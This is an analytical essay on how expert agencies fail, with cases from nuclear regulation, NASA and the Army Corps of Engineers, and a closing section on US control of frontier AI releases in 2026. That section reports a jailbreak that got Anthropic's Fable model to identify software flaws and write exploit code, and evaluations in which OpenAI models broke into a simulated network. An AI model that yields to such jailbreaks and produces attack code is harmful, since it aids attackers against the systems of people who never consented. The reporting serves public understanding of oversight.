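Some of the mistakes took expertise to find. Rasmussen's team had written that if radioactive strontium seeped into a fairly small river, its concentration would stay well below the legal limit. The reviewers redid the calculation with the study's own figures and got a concentration ten times the limit. A judge or an ordinary citizen might have noticed the soothing tone of the summary, but would probably have accepted the strontium claim.

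In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the agency had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary and no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Staff could send out further copies only with the Lewis review attached. Science Applications, Inc.'s technical reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, argued that the true risk was probably about a twelfth of the study's estimate but agreed that the error ranges were far too narrow.

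The reviewers also found value in the study. Rasmussen's team had put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million that officials expected, and had traced much of the risk to small leaks and human error. This was the study's most useful warning, and anyone who dismissed the whole study as propaganda would have missed it. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities in response. Ten weeks after Hendrie wrote to Congress, a small leak and human error caused the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

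Good reviewers were scarce because many of the people qualified to check the study worked for the reactor industry and had reasons to withhold criticism. A government that wants a second opinion on a specialised technology may have to pay for a rival team before it needs one.

### An economist and the Mississippi locks

Rasmussen's critics had his figures, but an agency can adjust its figures before outsiders see them, and reviewers may then need help from someone inside. In 1993 the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs American river works, began studying whether to spend about $1 billion lengthening locks on the Upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. Donald Sweeney, the economist who led the analysis, found by 1998 that the longer locks were not yet worth building, and his superiors replaced him.

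The result depended heavily on how readily farmers would send their grain elsewhere if congestion made barges more expensive. The more easily they could switch, the less they would gain from faster locks. In February 2000 Sweeney said in a sworn statement that senior officers had pressed staff to change the assumptions until construction looked worthwhile, and he submitted internal memos and emails as support. The Army's inspector general concluded later that year that officers had manipulated the analysis and that the Corps was generally biased towards large projects.

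In 2001 a panel of the National Research Council, which gives the government scientific advice, found the Corps's data too weak to justify the locks. It recommended trying cheaper measures first, such as scheduling barge traffic. The Corps redid the study, but in 2004 a second panel still found its economic analysis inadequate. Congress approved seven new locks in 2007 despite these public warnings. Legislators may want a project for reasons an economist would not count.

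The same 2007 Act required independent review of most Corps projects costing more than $45 million, a threshold Congress later raised to $200 million. The Corps must publish a written response to the reviewers but need not take their advice, which seems right because the reviewers are also unelected.

### Making it safe to speak up

Sweeney took his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency outside the Army. If the office finds a substantial likelihood of serious wrongdoing, the head of the accused agency must investigate and report back. The employee can comment on that report before the office sends it to the president and Congress. Without this route, Sweeney would have had to complain to the officers he was accusing or go to a newspaper.

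Whistleblowers also need protection from retaliation. Under a 1989 law, a federal employee need only show that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal or demotion. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Even so, the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, counted only three wins for whistleblowers in more than 200 cases at the main appeals court between 1994 and 2012. Congress then strengthened the law.

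Enforcement depends on officials whom the president can now remove more easily. President Trump dismissed the special counsel in February 2025. He also removed a member of the board that hears retaliation cases, and the board then lacked a quorum for about six months that year.

Ordinary whistleblower law does not cover most intelligence staff. For employees it does cover, the Merit Systems Protection Board cannot review whether an agency had good grounds to revoke a security clearance, and losing one can end a career in a secret programme. The law protects reports of wrongdoing, so it may not help an engineer who thinks a calculation is mistaken but accuses no one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate procedure for such disagreements. A panel examines the employee's written objection, and a senior manager has to answer it. An agency that relies on expert judgement needs a similar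 procedure, because technical doubts are far more common than misconduct.

### Delay and unequal resources

The usual objection to these procedures is that they take too long. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety regulator had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. Such delays harm people, since workers exposed to a dangerous dust keep breathing it until the agency finishes its rule. After *Calvert Cliffs*, reactor licensing nearly stopped for about eighteen months. In 2025 the Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway in Utah, for which officials had written a 3,600-page environmental statement. The Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies on such documents and complained that judges had held up too many projects.

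Procedure also favours people who can afford lawyers and engineers. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent about four-fifths of the comments, and public interest groups sent none on roughly half the rules. The D.C. Circuit had warned in 1971 that it was "unrealistic to assume" that an objector with enough information, energy and money would always turn up.

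The evidence on delay is mixed, however. Jason and Susan Yackee examined four decades of Interior Department rules in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found little sign that added procedures had seriously slowed them. Agencies can also skip the proposal stage for good cause or under another exception, and they did so for about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010. The slowest rules tend to be the most disputed, where scrutiny is most useful.

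If public comment were abolished, companies would still lobby, and their arguments would be harder for anyone else to see. It would be better to fund groups that can challenge those arguments. California's utility regulator, for example, makes utilities cover the costs of groups whose evidence contributes substantially to a decision.

### Decisions that escape the procedure

Many national security decisions skip these steps. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception* describes a lack of substantial scholarship on what counts as a "foreign affairs function", which leaves agencies room to read the phrase broadly.

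Export controls have an even wider exemption. The 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad exempts the department from ordinary judicial review as well as from the rule-making steps. In August 2022 officials wrote to the chip designer Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. The public learned of the letter because Nvidia told its investors. The department published a general rule in October and took comments afterwards. The government also used export controls on Anthropic's AI models in June 2026.

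A president who declares a national emergency can block foreign transactions without publishing a proposal or taking comments, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to presidents.

Speed and secrecy are sometimes justified, since a company that reads a proposed export ban can ship its stock before the ban begins. But the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) already has separate exceptions for secrets and urgent cases. Bonfield's *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA* examined whether those would be enough without the exemption for military and foreign affairs. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended narrowing that exemption and urged agencies to take comments voluntarily where they could, but Congress left the exemption in place.

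Courts can still decide whether the government had the legal power to act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency economic powers law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. Courts can also require basic fairness. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president forced it to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon.

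The evidence is much harder to challenge. In 2021 a judge blocked the Pentagon from listing the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, because the Pentagon's case rested largely on an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. The judge could examine that evidence because the listing was open to ordinary judicial review. An export control with equally thin support would probably survive a court challenge. People who think a control is too weak have even less chance of challenging it, since they can rarely show the direct harm needed to sue.

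Congress could let officials impose urgent controls immediately but have each control expire after six months unless they publish unclassified reasons for it and respond to public comments. Outside specialists with security clearances could check the secret evidence and tell Congress whether it supports the control.

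## Recognising an agency that is failing

An outside specialist with a security clearance still has to know what to look for, and different failures can look alike. A regulator that approves every application may be serving the industry, may lack the power to refuse, or may be getting good applications. More legal power would help a regulator that cannot refuse applications, but not one that is serving the industry.

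### Regulators that never refuse

A captured regulator can act but chooses not to, as Japan's nuclear regulator did over the tsunami risk at Fukushima. Outsiders can sometimes spot capture early because a known fault stays unresolved for years. The Soviet Union had a different problem, because it never gave its nuclear regulator enough independence for anyone to need to capture it.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine exploded during a test. That August, Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules, and foreign experts found this plausible. A Soviet court later sent six men to labour camps. The experts revised their view in the International Atomic Energy Agency report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after a Soviet commission re-examined the evidence.

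Operators shut down a reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into its core. At Chernobyl most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed out water, which absorbs some neutrons, from the bottom of the core, so power there could briefly rise. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered this in 1983. The chief design organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it intended to limit how far operators could raise the rods, but it never imposed the limit. The operators at Chernobyl probably made the power surge worse by pressing the emergency shutdown button.

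The Chernobyl operators were blamed for breaking rules that did not exist. Soviet officials said in 1986 that running the reactor below 700 megawatts was forbidden, but no document contained such a ban. The IAEA's advisers still thought the operators had behaved badly, because they changed the test on the spot and began it at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700.

At the time of the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet safety committee was only three years old and belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. Designers were supposed to list every departure from the safety standards, but they supplied no list for Chernobyl, and the authorities approved the design anyway. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the specialists who corrected the official story came from the Soviet regulator, which had been strengthened after the accident.

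An outsider trying to tell a weak regulator from a captured one can ask what it last refused and what happened next. If ministers overruled the refusal, the regulator is weak. If it has never refused anything despite knowing of serious faults, capture is more likely. Applications that companies withdrew or rewrote should count as refusals, since a strict regulator may rarely need to refuse one formally.

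Critics accuse the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of excessive caution, which can be hard to tell from a shortage of staff because both cause delay. In an understaffed agency, files sit unopened, while officials in an overcautious one work on the files but keep finding new questions and cannot name a standard that would lead them to say yes.

### When warnings do not reach the top

NASA had plenty of safety staff and written rules, but it lost two space shuttles after managers failed to act on their engineers' concerns. The original design of the shuttle's booster rockets was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rubber rings that sealed their joints, but in November 1981 engineers found that gas had burned one. They studied the damage, decided there was enough safety margin and flew again. More damaged rings came back over the next four years, and each safe landing made the damage easier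 to accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then met privately and withdrew the advice, although their engineers had not changed their minds. NASA's most senior launch officials did not hear about the argument before the launch. *Challenger* broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven.

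That evening's discussion compared only the flights with damaged rings, some of which had taken off in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights. Rings were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches were among the seven with damage would have been less than half of 1 per cent.

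After the Challenger disaster, many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, but Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the launch was safe. Both accounts are probably partly true, since Thiokol's managers did overrule their own engineers. But if Vaughan is even partly right, firing the managers is not enough, because their successors will inherit the same idea of what is normal.

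In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of *Columbia* during launch. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers saw no reason to photograph damage that they thought technicians could fix after landing. The foam had made a hole in the wing, and *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

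Outsiders had seen part of the problem years earlier. After *Challenger*, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters, but safety staff at its field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were checking. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA did not change it. A 1999 review found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. However, an outside panel had approved the programme's new contracting arrangements in 1996, so one reassuring review is weak evidence that an agency is not failing.

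The board's proposed technical authority would have had the power to "decide what is and is not an anomalous event", according to the text published by Spaceflight Now. This would have addressed Vaughan's problem by stopping the people who need the next launch from reclassifying a fault as normal. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence that NASA's reforms worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 missions without a loss was already about two in three.

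An outsider should look for repeated waivers of the same requirement, and for briefings in which nobody disagrees. In the US Navy's reactor programme, leaders tell managers to examine a decision critically themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion. Suppressed dissent leaves different evidence from capture by industry. A suppressed objection usually appears in a memo or an email but not in the slides shown to senior officials, whereas the leaders of a captured agency may have read the objection and sided with the industry anyway.

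### Forecasts that are always too high

An agency that forecasts the need for its own projects has a reason to exaggerate that need, as the Army Corps of Engineers did with its locks. France's reactor planning body, the PEON commission, also forecast how much electricity the country would use. Global Chance, a group critical of French nuclear policy, published a table comparing the commission's forecasts from 1964 to 1979 with actual consumption. Every forecast was too high. In 1973 the commission expected France to use 400 terawatt-hours in 1985 and 750 in 2000, but the country used about 303 and 430.

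Honest forecasters make mistakes too, and these errors were not independent, since most came from missing the same slowdown after the 1973 oil shock. The early forecasts were also close to the actual figures. But in 1979, several years into the slowdown, the commission still expected at least 530 terawatt-hours in 2000.

A better test is to compare what an agency publishes with what its staff tell each other. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, found that the state electricity company, EDF, raised its confidential cost forecasts faster than the commission raised its own. The official forecasts stopped following actual costs altogether in the 1990s, when insiders must have known that the newest reactors were far over budget.

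### Staying with one design

A programme can get stuck with a bad design even if its forecasts are honest, because factories, careers and half-built plants come to depend on that design. In 1965 the British government chose the British advanced gas-cooled reactor over an American design for the Dungeness B power station in Kent. The state electricity board had calculated that the British reactor's power would be about 7 per cent cheaper. Fred Lee, the minister of power, told Parliament that Britain had "hit the jackpot". Each Dungeness reactor was supposed to produce 600 megawatts, but the only working example of the design produced about 30.

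By 1970 Britain had ordered five of these stations, in three versions from three groups of companies, and none was generating electricity. The company building Dungeness B collapsed. The station first supplied power in 1983, about thirteen years late, and cost roughly four times the original estimate after adjusting for inflation. The economist David Henderson paired the programme with the Concorde airliner in *Two British Errors* (1977).

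Ministers, like the experts, refused to give up on British reactors. In 1973 the electricity board asked for American reactors, but ministers picked another British design, which they abandoned in 1978 without building a commercial station. Britain then ordered two more gas-cooled stations. The gas-cooled design did eventually work, and some of the reactors ran for more than forty years.

Outsiders could see the danger by the late 1960s, when the electricity boards were ordering more stations before the first one had run. The most useful question to ask an agency at that point is what result would make it stop. If its leaders cannot name one, or if nobody has costed an alternative, they are probably committed to the design whatever the evidence shows.

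### Losing the people who know

Governments can also ruin a competent agency. In early 2007 the Argentine government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index and took control of how the statistics institute calculated inflation. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that inflation was nearly three times the official rate. In 2011 the government fined private economists who had published their own estimates. A new government suspended the index after the 2015 election, and the institute needed months to rebuild it.

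After a purge, the replacements may not know the work, and everyone who stays learns what happens to people who report bad news. Prices are easy for outsiders to check, so Argentines knew within months that the official price figures were wrong. If a government purged a reactor inspectorate, outsiders might notice nothing until an accident.

An agency can lose just as much expertise through budget cuts that have no political motive. NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. An outsider trying to tell a purge from a cut can look at who left and when. If the people who left had worked on a finding that ministers disliked, and their replacements have no technical background, the motive was probably political.

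### The French exception

France after 1974 had several of these warning signs. A small group of state engineers made the decisions, the demand forecasts were too high, and Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which the safety regulators acted independently. Yet France built 58 reactors, which by 2000 supplied close to 80 per cent of its electricity.

In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that work would start on 13 reactors within two years. According to the magazine Works in Progress, his plan led to the fastest nuclear build-out ever. About three-quarters of the capacity came into service between 1980 and 1990. French reactors took an average of 76 months from the start of construction to grid connection, compared with 108 months in a large American sample.

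Grubler credits the speed to a single buyer, EDF, which had thousands of its own engineers. EDF ordered nearly identical reactors in batches, and when an engineer suggested an improvement, managers saved it for the next batch. In 1970 EDF also won a long dispute with the state's nuclear research agency, and France dropped its own gas-cooled reactor for an American design, a switch that Britain could not make.

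Researchers disagree about how much the cost of building French reactors rose. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler argued that reactors became more expensive as France gained experience. Working only from yearly spending totals, he estimated that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after inflation. In 2012 the national audit office published costs for the individual plants. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012) to calculate that costs grew by an average of 3.76 per cent a year, compared with 8.97 per cent on Grubler's estimates. In the audit figures, the most expensive pair of reactors cost about twice as much per kilowatt as the cheapest. Costs tended to fall as EDF repeated a design and to rise when it introduced a new one.

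Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors worldwide in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). *Not Dead Yet*, from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where Lovering worked, describes French costs in that study as "fairly stable—and low". In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that the study left out interest and ignored problems with the French data.

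Leaving out interest understates the cost of delay. The first French series took 63 months per reactor and the last took 126. If a builder spends evenly and pays 5 per cent interest, the interest adds about 14 per cent to the cost over 63 months and 32 per cent over 126. On those assumptions, if construction costs doubled without interest, they rose to about 2.3 times their original level with it, which is still well below Grubler's figure. The audit data are better than his estimates, so French costs probably rose substantially, but much less than in the US, where the last reactor cost about seven times as much per kilowatt as the first.

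France may have escaped the worst effects of weak regulation partly because American regulators had already examined the kind of reactor it copied. The same closed group of experts who chose that reactor later moved away from proven designs, and the results were worse. The last series of reactors, a new French design, took twice as long to build as the first. Superphénix, a fast breeder reactor meant to lead to the next generation, cost about 65 billion francs and closed after years of faults.

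The French public had little say in the country's nuclear programme. *Plea for Moratorium*, a newspaper report from April 1975, describes a national debate in full swing, but construction continued. François Mitterrand campaigned for president in 1981 on a pause and a referendum. After he won, parliament held a two-day debate and the programme became slightly smaller. The government published the full costs only in 2000, after the last reactor was complete. It held a national debate on energy in 2003, which opponents of nuclear power boycotted, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

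French voters never had a real chance to decide how many reactors they wanted. France built more than it needed, then exported about a fifth of the nuclear electricity and encouraged people to heat their homes with the rest. The surplus looks better now because it displaced fossil fuels, but Messmer did not order the reactors to limit climate change. A long debate in 1974 might well have slowed the programme. Publishing the costs and forecasts each year would probably have slowed it much less, and might have led EDF to cut its orders sooner.

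### The agencies nobody investigates

Governments hold inquiries into disasters, but few people write books about a water authority that prevented typhoid. Anyone who studies only the famous failures repeats the mistake made the night before the *Challenger* launch, when the discussion left out the flights without O-ring damage.

Studying only the agencies that failed cannot show whether secrecy is a warning sign, because successful agencies may be just as secretive. Suppose a country has 100 expert agencies, of which 20 fail, and 16 of those 20 made their decisions in secret. If 64 of the 80 successful agencies were also secretive, the failure rate would be 20 per cent for both secretive and open agencies, so secrecy would have made no difference. If only 40 of the 80 were secretive, the failure rate would be 29 per cent for secretive agencies and 9 per cent for open ones. Secrecy would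 then be a useful warning sign, although most secretive agencies would still succeed.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at successes, comparing NASA with two Navy safety programmes and with the Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. Including successes is better than looking only at accidents, but the board chose the three programmes because they had done well, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in ways other than these checks.

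A fair comparison would start with a list of agencies drawn up when they were founded, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers would define failure in advance, including the harm from delay and from projects wrongly refused. People who did not know the outcomes would then look for warning signs in documents from the time. The study would also need to include similar decisions by elected politicians, who make expensive mistakes too, as Britain's ministers did in 1974.

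Nobody seems to have done this for agencies that control dangerous technologies. Until somebody does, the signs below are reasons to ask for evidence, and an agency that shows one of them may still be doing its job well.

| Failure | Early sign | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Known faults stay unresolved although the regulator could act | Every open safety finding, with its age and who decided to wait |
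| Powerless regulator | Its superiors are also responsible for output | Past refusals, withdrawn applications and what happened after each |
| Suppressed dissent | Repeated waivers for the same fault, and briefings without disagreement | Engineers' original memos alongside the briefings based on them |
| Forecasts that serve the programme | Errors nearly always in the same direction | Old forecasts, both internal and published, next to the results |
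| Commitment to one design | New orders before the first unit has worked | A costed alternative from another team, and the result that would stop the programme |
| Excessive caution | New questions keep replacing answered ones | The standard for approval, and other regulators' decisions on the same design |
| Competence lost in a purge | Senior specialists leave after a disputed finding | Reasons for each departure, and the replacements' qualifications |

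## Judging how the US government controls the release of advanced AI models

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models in a single evening. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request. Several government offices now share control over frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The government's best technical testers have had little influence on these decisions, and the White House has kept the rules secret.

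### Who does what

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, often before release, and has completed more than 40 evaluations. It cannot require developers to provide a model for testing, and it cannot delay a model's release if it has concerns.

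President Trump gave security agencies the larger role in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests that measure only skill at cyberattacks. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would therefore not be covered if it did poorly on those tests. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners" that officials help choose, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

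The order calls this scheme voluntary, does not authorise a licensing requirement, and creates no rights enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order neither defined a covered model nor provided new funding.

Officials finished the detailed framework by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They have not published it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, and no report of its publication has appeared since. According to one leaked provision, the framework does not restrict open models, which anyone can download,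 once developers have released them.

### The June shutdown

Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. In April the company gave the first Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking requests. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that officials knew about the release in advance and did not object.

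On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had first mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and was also worried about rival companies' models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

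On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The two sides disagree about how much warning he got. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

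Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of the company's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the department let roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again.

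The department lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had promised the government more access to future models before release. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

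OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it instead released them first to a small group of vetted American organisations, on 26 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch in early July.

### How serious the jailbreak was

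Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Freifeld (2026).

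David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government has published nothing to support this claim. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its tests are not neutral evidence. But based on the public evidence, this jailbreak did not justify a worldwide shutdown.

Officials may also have been worried about foreign access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. If foreign access to Mythos was the real worry, the department could have restricted only that model. Its letter gave no specific reasons,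 so outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered most.

### Who decided, and under what law

Lutnick signed the letter, but he may not have been the main decision-maker. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a struggle for influence among Sacks, Bessent, the president's chief of staff Susie Wiles, and several business leaders, in which Lutnick apparently mattered less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

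CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, with little effect on what happened. Its director, Chris Fall, joined technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. CAISI's researchers later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The only public account of CAISI's findings came from Anthropic, the company it was testing, because the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

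The department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice like the one it sent Nvidia in 2022. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation the department cited this time deals with military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China. The order, however, covered nearly every foreigner.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer in Paris sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign company can partly copy a model by training another model on its answers. But a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still do not treat releasing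 such a program to a foreigner in the US as an export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That argument supports blocking those answers better than it supports banning all foreign use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

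Since export controls are exempt from ordinary judicial review, Anthropic's main option in court was to argue that the department had exceeded its powers. FedEx made that argument about a different use of the 2018 export control law and lost, partly because the appeals court deferred to the executive on national security, according to *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, as published by Hall Approved.

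Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and had its models back within three weeks. One of its customers, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to stop. The legal question is therefore still open, and the department could send a similar letter at any time.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

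CAISI was losing influence well before the shutdown. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, and some officials thought the feud explained his removal. In May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but White House officials had the announcement taken down.

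In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop issuing public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI had not resumed the reports by November, three months after the framework was finished.

Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute now also runs CAISI. In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

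Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money, which it needs. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a government loan raises this year's total to about $15 million.

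The UK AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, roughly eight times its regular budget and almost six times its total budget for this year. Both budget ratios imply that the British institute spends between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos credited the British institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This difference may partly reflect what each body is allowed to disclose.

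The British institute also publishes results that might embarrass a developer. On 1 December it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were switched off, and nobody was defending the network. CAISI could once have published similar results.

But the British institute has no more legal power than CAISI. It depends on companies to give it their models and on ministers to let it speak publicly. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, which helps its findings reach the top of government but hardly makes it independent. A British government that disliked its reports could probably silence it as quickly as the White House silenced CAISI.

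### Promises and requests

In September the president tried a lighter approach. Six AI companies signed a one-page accord promising internal safety controls, outside audits and board supervision. As of November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have a board committee check their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

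The newest dispute is about research rather than the release of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and told the government about them. In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

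In their reply of 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Two days earlier, the administration had assured AI companies that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

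Caution is reasonable because replacing a broken code across millions of computers can take years. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it benefits when others don't know about a weakness. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because other countries and companies may make the same discoveries. The government has not publicly explained its request, so outsiders cannot judge whether a pause would mainly protect the public's data or the NSA's ability to read other people's.

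### The government's case and its critics

The government's best argument is that it acted quickly, about a day after Jassy's warning, while a new regulation would have taken months. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials believed, attackers could have used it during those months. A Commerce spokesman also said the department had dealt with its main concerns "in just two weeks", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

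Secrecy is also useful because publishing a jailbreak shows others how to repeat it, and because developers find it harder to train a model to pass classified tests. The president, unlike a panel of engineers, has to answer to voters if a released model helps someone shut down a hospital.

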